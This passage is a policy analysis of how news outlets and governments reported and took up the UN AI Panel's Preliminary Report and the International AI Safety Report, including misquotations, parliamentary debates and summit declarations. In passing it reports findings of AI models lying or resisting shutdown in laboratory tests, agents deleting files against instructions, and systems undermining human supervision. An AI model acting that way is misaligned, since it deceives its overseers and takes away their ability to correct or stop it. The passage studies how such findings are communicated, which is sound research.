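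After that, it is understandable that outside journalists confuse the Panel with the UN. The Next Web's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* attributes the findings to the UN, although the report does not represent the UN's views.

### Cuts, denominators and advice

Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Ressa as saying that "The risks ... are too high". It marked the cut, but readers could not tell that the missing words were "to societies, to security, and to our species". The Panel's findings support the claims about societies and security, but not the one about the species. Xinhua's editor may simply have wanted a shorter quotation. Some readers will suspect censorship, although Xinhua printed Bengio's warning about catastrophic harm in full.

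The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News paraphrased all three parts in Arabic in *فريق الأمم المتحدة العلمي المستقل يطلق أول تقييم عالمي لفرص الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). However, its description of the risks translates roughly as "extremely high" instead of "too high", which turns Ressa's judgement into a description of the risks' size. The newspaper also wrote that safeguards "do not" keep pace with AI, which is closer to the report than the press release's "cannot".

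The Indian Express wrote that the United States accounts for about 75% of global AI computing capacity. The figure is the US share of capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, a list that leaves out smaller sites and any that their owners keep secret. A country that spreads its chips across many small data centres, or discloses little about them, could have a larger share of the world total than of this list. The newspaper quoted the correct basis for the figure two paragraphs later, so a careful reader could have noticed the difference.

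The Indian Express can also cite the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in its defence, because the Panel itself wrote, in a caption beneath two charts of spending and revenue, that the US hosts "close to 75% of global artificial intelligence compute capacity". The Panel was similarly inconsistent about AI systems that resist being shut down. The summary places this behaviour "in laboratory settings", but the chapter on measurement mentions models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down" without saying where this happened, and describes deception as "increasingly observed in practice". A journalist could therefore quote the report accurately without mentioning the laboratory.

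Several outlets presented the Panel's evidence as advice. The Indian Express wrote that the report "calls for" policies such as wider access to computing power. The Panel had written that improving access "would reduce dependency", which describes an effect. The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, wrote that the report "urged" governments to cooperate and invest in expertise. The journalists had some basis for this, since the Panel did write that closing the gaps "requires sustained investment".

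The National also changed the Panel's meaning by replacing one word. The Panel described AI agents that work with little or no human *oversight*, but the newspaper wrote *regulation*. Oversight here means that a person checks what the agent does, whereas regulation means law, so an agent can work for hours without oversight and still be subject to many laws.

Coverage of the February report had similar problems. *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the German technology site heise online, says the report's authors call for stronger critical infrastructure, but they make no recommendations. The English version also refers to "general artificial intelligence", which many readers understand as AI that matches people at everything, whereas Bengio and colleagues wrote about *general-purpose* AI. Heise used software to help translate the article from German, so the journalist may not be responsible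 for that error. The article notes that a risk of losing control "still exists" but omits the report's finding that current systems lack the capabilities for it. It does keep the qualification that AI had matched human writers at persuasion "in experimental environments".

### Five questions for checking a story

These cases suggest five questions that a press officer, or any reader with the report open, can ask about a story.

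| Question | What to compare | A failure from July |
|---|---|---|
| Is the speaker right? | Who made the claim, and whether as a finding or as advice | Kawamori gave Guterres's words to Ressa |
| Is the certainty kept? | Words such as "may", "could" and "one study" | The Next Web had a window that "remains open" closing |
| Is the scope kept? | What a number is a share of, and which systems or tasks it covers | The Indian Express applied a figure for 500 clusters to the world |
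| Are the conditions kept? | "In laboratory settings", "if this rate continues" | UN News promised agents that can do weeks of work |
| Are benefits and risks both there? | The headline and the text, separately | dpa-AFX put only risks in its headline |

The checker should compare the story first with the text the journalist probably used, such as a press release, and then with the full report. If the journalist accurately copied an error in the release, correcting the newspaper story won't stop other journalists from repeating the mistake.

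### Two stories checked in full

The Straits Times ran the first Reuters account for readers in Singapore as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Abdulla (2026) wrote *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control* for Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster in Iraq. He attended the press conference, so he could question both co-chairs, and he had more time because he published a day later.

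| Question | The Straits Times | Abdulla |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Partly. Gives Bengio's warning to the Panel, then quotes him by name | Mostly. Guterres's "my message" becomes "our message" |
| Certainty | Partly. Keeps "may" but drops "one study" | Yes. Keeps "one study's measure" and "could" |
| Scope | No. Certain software tasks become AI's tasks in general | No. Violating instructions becomes escaping human control |
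| Conditions | Partly. "Potentially" stands in for "if this rate continues" | Yes, but the laboratory comes late |
| Benefits and risks | Both in the text, only risks in the headline | No benefits |

The worst error in the Reuters account concerns the doubling time. According to Reuters, AI's "task complexity is doubling every four to seven months", potentially allowing it to do work that takes "humans" days or weeks. The Panel's summary refers to the length of certain software tasks, and to human programmers. A labour minister who read only the Reuters account might conclude that AI was improving this quickly at every kind of office work. The word "complexity" may come from one of the Panel's chart captions, but there the Panel makes clear that the tasks are in software engineering and research.

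Reuters also understated some findings, which a checker looking only for exaggeration would miss. It wrote that AI "could be exploited" for cyberattacks, although the Panel reported that criminals already use it to help carry them out.

Reuters improved on the press release in one respect by dropping the words "Its message is clear" from Guterres's sentence about the rising cost of waiting, so the claim read as his own opinion.

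Abdulla was more careful with the evidence, but his headline and first sentence go beyond it. An AI agent that deletes a file it was told to keep has violated an instruction, but its owner can still switch it off. The Panel raises loss of control elsewhere as a growing risk, but its sentence about guarantees is about instructions. Abdulla then wrote that some systems "had resisted human attempts to shut them down", and did not mention the laboratory until two paragraphs later.

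He also did not mention any benefits, although both co-chairs had described some at the press conference, including uses in health and agriculture. He told readers that the full report was available in six languages, but only the summary was. He quoted Bengio on AI designed for "harder answers", where the United Nations transcript has "honest answers". The transcript is automatic and contains mistakes too, but "honest" fits the rest of the sentence much better.

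Adding up the results for each story would be a mistake because some errors matter much more than others. Leaving out "certain software tasks" could affect how a government plans for unemployment, while the word "our" in the Guterres quotation would hardly change what anyone does.

### What led the news in different countries

Reuters' main account and Pakistan Today's *UN panel warns AI could pose catastrophic risks* (2026) opened with the catastrophic risks. Several African outlets opened with other points. In Kenya, Naliaka's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* (2026) led with measurement and governance. Media Rights Agenda in Nigeria emphasised the investment and institutions that countries need before they can benefit. *UN report warns AI advancing faster than safeguards as global risks grow*, from South African public broadcaster Channel Africa, led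 with safeguards but mentioned opportunities in the same sentence.

The news agency IPS, which focuses on development, opened *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) with governments' limited capacity to regulate AI and the disadvantage this could create for countries without good evidence. Its reporter had asked at the press conference why the Global South was falling behind in using AI, so the opening probably reflects the agency's usual interests.

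What a newspaper leads on seems to depend at least as much on who supplies the story as on the newspaper's country. The headlines may suggest that Asian newspapers worry about catastrophe and African ones about development, but the Asian headlines came largely from one Reuters text, which an editor in Nairobi could also have bought. Both kinds of story appeared in India, where the Business Standard ran the Reuters account, while The Indian Express led on governments' struggle to keep up and gave a long section to the gap in computing power.

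### What systematic studies can add

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compared AI coverage on a much larger scale, sorting news from six world regions by the type of risk it discussed. In one region, 50.9% of the coverage dealt with societal risks, 32.9% with legal and rights-related risks, 14.1% with cognitive risks, 7.6% with content safety and 6.7% with existential risks. These add up to more than 100%, presumably because one article can discuss several risks. Existential risks were most prominent in Europe and the Middle East, at just 9% of coverage.

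*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared media coverage of AI risks in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Attention to particular risks varied by country, and media in some countries put more emphasis on malicious use. Media in all six gave the least coverage to privacy and security, and to the risks of people's interaction with AI, such as over-reliance and loss of human agency. These interaction risks appeared in 9.3% of the coverage.

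The July headlines look unusual beside these figures. "Catastrophic" is broader than "existential", so the numbers are not directly comparable, but severe risks were much more prominent in coverage of this report than existential risks normally are in news about AI. One likely reason is that the press release quoted a co-chair talking about them. A panel's report can also bring neglected subjects into the news. UN News, dpa-AFX and The National all mentioned deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce their users' beliefs, an example of the kind of risk that journalists in the six countries covered least.

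Neither study shows whether journalists reported the evidence accurately, because the researchers classified articles by subject and did not compare them with their sources. *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage* (Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues, 2016) comes closer. It compares the IPCC's summaries with newspaper and scientific coverage from 1990 to 2014, using software that scores how readable and emotional a text is. The summaries remained hard to read, while coverage in quality newspapers became more readable and more emotional.

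Journalists have good reason to rewrite a summary that is hard to read, and each rewrite can introduce errors. An easier summary should reduce that risk, but plain texts still need at least as much checking as technical ones. The UN's explainer was easy to read, and journalists copied its mistakes because it was convenient.

*Dominant frames in legacy and social media coverage of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (O'Neill, Williams and colleagues, 2015) examines how British and American media and Twitter users framed the report, which the IPCC released in three main parts. Coverage of the first part, on physical science, often presented the subject as a dispute over whether the science was settled. Coverage of the second, on the effects of climate change, commonly used the language of disaster or security. The third, on reducing emissions, received far less attention than the other two. If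 AI coverage follows the same pattern, a thematic brief about remedies will struggle to get as much publicity as one about danger, and the UN Panel should not expect a later brief to correct an impression left by the first headlines.

A proper study of accuracy would collect every story about a report within, say, two weeks of its release, in several languages, and draw a random sample. Two people would independently answer the five questions for each story, and the researchers would report how often they agreed. They would also need to count original texts and reprints separately, because an error repeated in four copies of a Reuters story is still one journalist's mistake, even though it reaches four sets of readers.

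### Do quiet warnings lose to loud ones?

At the July press conference, Ressa told a Reuters reporter that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and that quiet "loses to loud in the system we now live in". Coverage of her own report only partly supports this claim.

Neither Reuters account mentions her most dramatic phrase, the risk to "our species", and Xinhua cut it. Bengio's sentence was reported much more widely, appearing in both Reuters accounts, Xinhua, UN News, dpa-AFX and, in paraphrase, Shorouk News. Its frightening phrase, "catastrophic harm", came with a hedge, since Bengio said only that science cannot rule the harm out. Headline writers kept some hedges too, writing that AI "may" or "could" pose catastrophic risks.

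Gaps in the evidence are hard to make into news, and they received less prominent coverage than the other findings. Reuters reported that it "remains unclear" whether productivity gains will lead to broader growth or affect jobs, but only in the middle of the story. None of the headlines was about a gap in the evidence.

Convenience explains much of this, even if loud claims have no advantage over quiet ones. Journalists could copy Bengio's sentence from the press release, while the list of evidence gaps was on page 45 of an English or French PDF. The UN could test this explanation at the next launch by including an important uncertainty in a co-chair's quotation. If journalists still left it out, Ressa's explanation would look stronger.

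She was also talking about how information spreads online, which cannot be learned from the text of a newspaper article. The Panel cites evidence that algorithms designed to hold people's attention amplify emotionally charged content, which supports her claim with regard to social media. A news organisation could test the claim directly by showing randomly chosen readers the same article under one of two headlines, one about catastrophic risks and the other about benefits and risks, and then comparing how many people opened the article, how many shared it and what they remembered. Comparing the popularity of the two Reuters accounts would prove little, because they appeared in different newspapers with different readers.

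### Correcting the record

The UN's own pages were the easiest for it to correct, but it was slow to correct at least one of them. Ressa's interview still contained Guterres's words on 28 July, three weeks after the Geneva meeting that Kawamori's article previewed. Press offices usually ask newspapers for corrections in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the UN approached Reuters or anyone else.

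The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report handled a smaller change more openly in February. It ended its reissued press release with a note saying that the new version had an extra link in the first paragraph and another quotation. Neither was a correction, but journalists who had used the first version could see at once that the findings had not changed. UN News could add a similar note to the interview, giving the date and the correct speaker's name.

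When the press misreports a claim, the UN should first ask the news agencies for a correction. If Reuters sends out a corrected text, every newspaper that bought the story can use it, although some will not. The request should be short and should quote the sentence as printed and the sentence in the report, with its page number. The press office should also be selective, because editors will take it more seriously if it objects to "task complexity is doubling" than if it complains about an ellipsis. It must never use a correction to ask for a more favourable story.

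The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could use its report's web page to list the claims that journalists most often get wrong, with the correct version beside each. It could also attach corrections to its thematic briefs. The Panel acknowledges in the report's introduction that any snapshot of such a fast-moving field needs "a commitment to revision". The list should start with the caption about global computing capacity, because until the Panel corrects it, journalists who repeat the error can cite the Panel as their source.

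## Checking what policymakers take up

Uptake means traceable use of a report in a law, declaration, debate or official decision. A newspaper can report a finding accurately without any government using it. Uptake is hard to measure because "use" has several meanings. The American sociologist Carol Weiss set them out in a 1979 article after years of work with the US government, according to AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. Three of these meanings matter most for AI reports.

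| Use | Invented example | Trace | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding a question | A ministry reads that a safeguard often fails and makes testing it compulsory | A document that gives the finding as the reason, and an earlier draft without it | Yes, but such documents are rare and often private |
| Changing how people understand a problem | Officials start to plan separately for AI misuse and AI malfunction | New categories, definitions or questions in official papers | Partly, because wording is traceable but people forget where they got an idea |
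| Defending a position already taken | A minister cites a report in support of a bill written the year before | A citation that appears after the decision | Easily, but a count may mistake it for influence |

Research probably influences policymakers most often by changing how they understand a problem. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* quotes Weiss's observation that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, likewise criticise the common picture of a single decision-maker who starts with a question, finds the evidence and applies it. Counting citations will therefore miss a lot of influence and include some citations that changed nothing.

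People can also learn from helping to produce research, which the William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* lists as "process use". Conversations between the *International AI Safety Report*'s government-nominated advisers and their colleagues at home may have mattered more than any citation, but they would rarely appear in a public document.

### The International AI Safety Report in Parliament

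One of the clearest uses is in a briefing that the House of Lords Library wrote for British peers before a debate on 8 January 2026. It used the 2025 edition to explain how people might lose control of AI. Loss of control is *passive* when people stop supervising a system properly, perhaps because it works too fast or they trust it too much, and *active* when the system itself undermines supervision. Ten of the briefing's 44 notes cite the report, and one of those also cites the first Key Update. The briefing also included the main caveat, that experts agree current systems cannot undermine human control.

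A peer who read the briefing would have learned to distinguish two problems that had seemed to be one, so this is a good example of changed understanding. But the report did not cause the debate. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that Lord Fairfax of Cameron based his question on a warning from the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

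The briefing's policy proposals also came from other organisations. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted compulsory testing before release, the research organisation RAND wanted plans for containing an incident, and the campaign group ControlAI wanted a ban on superintelligent AI. This is a side effect of the rule against scientists making recommendations, because readers then have to get them from others, including campaigners.

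Lord Tarassenko cited the second edition in the Lords on 3 February 2026, the day it came out (Hansard, 2026). He called it a "key finding" that AI capabilities were "improving more quickly than anticipated", and asked the government to set up an expert group to investigate. The nearest heading in the executive summary by Bengio and colleagues is "Capabilities are improving rapidly but unevenly", which does not compare progress with expectations. Unless he had an advance copy, Tarassenko had only hours to read the report, so he may well have wanted such a group already. Lord Leong, answering for the government, described the AI Security Institute's tests of new models. He did not mention the report, although the institute helps to run its secretariat.

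Critics have also used the report as a standard for judging the government that sponsored it. In evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, they criticised the government for having no plan to deal with the risks in "their own International AI Safety Report". The phrase "their own" is unhelpful to Bengio's team because it suggests that some people in Westminster regard the report as a government document.

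There is little sign that either edition brought a British AI law closer. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, before the first full edition was published. By December 2025, according to the House of Lords Library, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". On 16 July 2026, two weeks after the UN Panel published its Preliminary Report, ten speakers discussed AI legislation in the Lords. None of them mentioned either body's work, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister defended regulating AI sector by sector and, in three of her answers, cited the AI Security Institute as a source of expertise.

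Britain may be a poor place to look for the direct influence of an international report, because its ministers can ask their own technical institute. Governments without such an institute have more reason to rely on the report, but their officials may also produce fewer searchable documents.

Some governments simply summarise the findings. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) repeats the report's three types of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. (The page is dated February 2025, a year too early.) The department adds its own conclusion that uncertainty about the future "highlights a further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to manage risk properly, but this is too general to commit anyone to a particular action.

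In the July debate, a British peer said that Australia would adopt mandatory standards for AI. The web page does not mention the standards, and a government can have many reasons for regulating AI, so the page and the standards do not show that the report influenced Australia's decision.

### Two declarations and a code

The first full edition of the report, which the Bletchley summit had led to, came out 12 days before the Paris summit of February 2025. In the Paris closing statement (AI Action Summit, 2025), 60 signatories praised the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul and promised to keep addressing AI's risks "to information integrity", but they did not mention the report. The United States and the UK did not sign. Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *AI Action Summit* that the summit had sidelined discussion of risks.

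The timetable may partly explain the omission. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) printed a 30 January draft of the statement, so diplomats had a full text one day after the report appeared. Some governments could have known the findings earlier because their nominees had reviewed the report. But a panel that wants to influence a summit declaration should publish before diplomats start drafting, probably months before the summit.

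The signatories did reaffirm their commitment to create the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. Governments may support future research to prepare for a decision or to postpone one. An observer would have to see what the same governments did once the research was available to tell which.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 is a better test because the hosts knew about the report. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, wrote in a foreword to the report that the summit would "showcase" it. Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in the Indian government, wrote in another foreword that safety and security "remain critical priorities". Yet neither "risk" nor "safety" appears in the declaration as printed in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). The closest passage describes understanding "the potential security aspects" as important, then endorses voluntary, industry-led measures.

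Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations signed the declaration. Any of them could have objected to a sentence about severe risks, so the declaration shows only what all of them would accept. Anything more specific had to go into a separate document, such as the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments described in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

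The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. It may be a weaker case than it first seems, because four of the nine chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting (Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake, Daniel Privitera and Markus Anderljung) also appear in the credits of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

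Companies that sign the chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The February report covers nearly all of these, but the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page never mentions it. The drafters attribute their list to "international approaches" and refer to provisions of the AI Act, which became law before the report's first full edition came out. They do name a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft.

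The definitions also differ. In the code, loss of control means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is less extreme than what Bengio and colleagues mean by the term. The overlap therefore shows that some of the same experts worked on both documents, but not that the drafters took their ideas from the report.

The code does give the report a possible way to influence companies. Signatories must consider relevant information from initiatives that the EU's AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. If the office endorsed the *International AI Safety Report*, signatories would have to consider its findings, and researchers could study the endorsement as a decision with a known date.

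### Claims about California and China

The most impressive claims of uptake come from a private discussion in July 2026, summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed SB 53, a Californian law whose rules on reporting AI incidents draw, according to the summary, on the *International AI Safety Report* and the state's own report about frontier AI. Participants also said that the international report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law and shape efforts to track these risks.

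If this is right, lawmakers in two very different political systems have built the report into their laws, which matters far more than a mention in a debate. But the summary quotes no clause from either law. The meeting's rules also kept the speakers anonymous, so readers cannot ask them which clauses they meant.

Both claims are fairly easy to check. For California, a researcher would look for mentions of the international report in the law, the official analyses of the bill and the state's frontier AI report. The state report matters because lawmakers may have taken an idea from it without reading the international one. For China, a researcher would check whether the law groups risks in the same three ways as the international report. That grouping is unusual, so finding it in the law would be good evidence of borrowing. A shared mention of cyberattacks would show very little, because almost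 everyone who writes about AI risk mentions them.

### What came out of Geneva

The Preliminary Report had its first formal test at the Global Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 UN member states took part, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports delegations from 163 countries among more than 3,000 participants.

The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, not an agreement between governments. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's technology office (ODET), reports that the co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence". Two of these were that AI holds great promise, provided countries build "capacity, not access alone", and that gaps in infrastructure, data and skills still determine who can benefit.

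The phrase about capacity closely resembles the Panel's argument that the AI divide depends on countries' ability to influence the technology as well as their access to it. But governments had also stressed capacity independently of the Panel. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers had collected over six months, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The co-chairs may have taken the idea from the Panel, from governments or from both.

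Researchers could compare the submissions with the co-chairs' summary. An idea that appears in the summary and the Preliminary Report, but in none of the submissions, could plausibly have come from the Panel. This would not be conclusive, because the Panel's co-chairs had briefed the General Assembly in June and delegates also talk to each other.

Some participants in the July discussion thought the Panel had made a difference, saying its report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the Geneva debate abstract and could not see what would follow from it. These are informed impressions, and they suggest the Panel changed people's understanding of AI rather than any decision.

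Guterres made several proposals in Geneva, and the Panel is a more likely source for some than for others.

| Proposal | Could it have come from the Panel? |
|---|---|
| Controls on autonomous weapons | No. The Panel does not cover military AI, and Guterres was repeating an earlier call |
| Renewable energy for all AI data centres by 2030 | Probably not. The Panel lists the environment among its evidence gaps |
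| A pledge on child safety | Possibly. The Panel covers harm to children, but so do many campaigners |
| Guaranteed access for developing countries | Possibly, but governments had already asked for help with capacity |

IISD (2026) also lists "red lines", or limits that nobody should cross, among the four priorities Guterres set out. An obvious earlier source is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. According to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), over 300 prominent people launched the call at the UN, and a British peer told the Lords in January about joining it.

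The UN's earlier advisory body on AI had a more definite effect, since governments adopted its proposals for a panel and a dialogue. But an article in Tech Policy Press points out that the Global Digital Compact largely omitted the body's warnings about the concentration of AI in a few companies. Creating a forum is much easier than taking on powerful companies, so governments may be more receptive to a panel's institutional ideas than to its uncomfortable findings.

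### Timing and rival causes

In November 2026, two calls for international action might have looked like responses to the Panel. Al Jazeera reported that Guterres wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. A week later, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

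Both proposals fit the Panel's findings and came after the Preliminary Report, but they also came after the Hugging Face incident and several new AI models, any of which could have prompted them. Since the day the report came out, Guterres had been urging governments not to wait. For either proposal to count as uptake, its proposer would have to cite the Panel or give one of its findings as a reason. A citation by the British government would be better evidence than one by Guterres, whose organisation created the Panel.

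The Lords debates show how many other sources compete for politicians' attention. On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Hansard (2026). The peer who spoke about red lines in that debate also cited a cyber-espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic had detected. Five days later, Baroness Berger quoted the head of the International Monetary Fund. At a conference in September, British lawmakers called for the licensing of advanced AI, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026).

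The peer in the January debate quoted Bengio's personal warning that AI systems show "signs of self-preservation", and introduced him as "one of the godfathers of AI development". The peer added that the systems were "choosing their own survival over human safety", which sounds much more dangerous than the failed or detected attempts that Bengio and colleagues describe. A researcher counting references to Bengio would have to separate his personal warnings from his report's findings, or the count would overstate the report's influence.

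These sources may also be connected. An MI5 analyst could have read the *International AI Safety Report* before the agency's head gave his warning, in which case the report influenced the January debate both directly and through his warning. Only interviews or internal papers could establish that.

### Did warnings provoke resistance?

Resistance to a warning is also evidence of how reports are received, since policymakers who reject a warning have noticed it. The summits' names seem to show growing resistance to talk of safety. The AI Safety Summit of 2023 was followed by the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi meeting as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI.

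The reports are unlikely to have caused this change. "Safety" had disappeared from the title by May 2024, eight months before the first full edition came out. The hosts also had their own priorities. France wanted to discuss investment and the public interest as well as risk, and India wanted wider access to AI. A name can change because other subjects have become more important, even if no one has rejected the evidence on safety.

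American opposition to UN involvement also began too early for the Preliminary Report to have caused it. The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members almost five months before the Panel published anything. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government access to new models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues report that the US took part only at working level in Geneva and that its representative spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

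The US government seems to object mainly to international authority over AI, rather than to alarming language. At the summits, it refused to sign the Paris statement, which was mild and hardly mentioned severe risks, but endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which emphasised voluntary measures and national sovereignty. Softer warnings from the Panel would probably not have changed that objection.

Dramatic language can still make warnings easier for opponents to attack. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". A prediction of human extinction is easier to mock than a finding that most countries cannot inspect the AI systems they depend on. A politician who dismisses the extinction claim may also persuade listeners to ignore the better-supported findings published with it.

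Trump's tone later softened, even though prominent warnings continued, including Bengio's to the Security Council. By early November, according to Reuters, he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the US far behind China. Yet Bloomberg reported later that month that he still opposed "any form of robust regulation". The softer tone fits poorly with the theory that alarm simply provokes resistance, but one politician's remarks cannot settle the matter, especially when cyberattacks and other events were also in the news.

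An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would give legislative staff the same findings with or without a phrase such as "to our species", then ask whether they supported a particular measure and why. If alarm provokes resistance, support should be lower among those who saw the phrase. If it only gives opponents something to criticize, support should be about the same in both groups, but opponents who saw the phrase would mention it when explaining their view.

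### What officials know and whom they trust

Debates give some evidence of what legislators understand, and the Lords exchange of 3 February is not reassuring. Lord Leong said that "some experts" believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Baroness Berger then thanked him for indicating that superintelligent AI was "expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years". He had only described what some experts thought possible within about four years. Lord Ranger of Northwood later said that most experts predicted artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all".

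None of the three speakers named a source for the dates. The report published that day contained forecasts and scenarios, but a peer would have had to find them in a long document before the afternoon's questions. One page of expert forecasts, with the range of opinion and the date of each survey, would have helped these speakers more than another warning about the speed of progress.

It is harder to tell whom legislators trust, because people cite sources for many reasons, including their opponents' respect for those sources. In the same exchange, legislators referred to the IMF, a Californian law and Elon Musk. Lord Markham, who mentioned Musk's forecast of a world of abundance, was partly joking and said he did not know whether the forecast was right.

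Oweke, who negotiated for developing countries at the UN, writes that governments see a scientific body as legitimate when it responds to their priorities, represents different national circumstances and pays attention to politics. He also reports wide agreement among governments that the UN Panel needed protection from large technology companies. This is one negotiator's experience, but it suggests that officials could lose trust in a panel because of its links with industry, even if they accept its science.

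The submissions before Geneva suggest another problem. If governments care most about building capacity, they may pay little attention to a warning about loss of control unless it explains what that would mean for a country with few AI specialists. The Panel could report, for example, which safety tests a small team can run and which need access that only the developer can give. This would be evidence rather than advice, and would address the priorities of both governments and the groups that put safety first.

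### Showing that a report changed a decision

To show influence, researchers have to establish what a government would have done without the report. The best evidence would be a series of drafts. Suppose a labour ministry's draft plan contains a national retraining scheme in May, but a pilot and a new hiring survey in September. If an internal note from July cites the mixed evidence on retraining, and officials independently give the same explanation in interviews, the report probably changed the decision. Researchers would also need to check whether a budget cut or a new minister explains the change just as well.

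Researchers could try this on a small scale with the Paris statement, because both the 30 January draft and the final version are public. Comparing the two would show whether diplomats moved closer to the report's findings in the days after its publication, but not what they had learned from earlier drafts of the report.

Experiments can provide stronger evidence about smaller decisions. Researchers could recruit 600 officials, give the executive summary to a random half, and ask everyone to divide an imaginary budget between several AI policies. If 40% of the officials without the summary chose to fund better data on hiring, the study would have a good chance of detecting a rise of about 11 percentage points. Researchers could also ask a few factual questions, such as which tasks the "four to seven months" figure refers to, to see whether officials who changed their minds had understood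 the evidence.

Officials may treat an imaginary budget differently from a real one, though, because they don't have to answer to a minister for it. The UN Panel could get closer to real decisions by offering detailed briefings to interested parliaments in random order. For the first few months, researchers could compare the questions, amendments and spending proposals in parliaments that had received a briefing with those in parliaments still waiting for one.

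Researchers should also count decisions not to act. A minister who drops a plan after reading that it has little evidence behind it has used the report just as much as one who introduces a new law. Officials rarely announce such decisions, so researchers would have to ask them what they had planned before the briefing.
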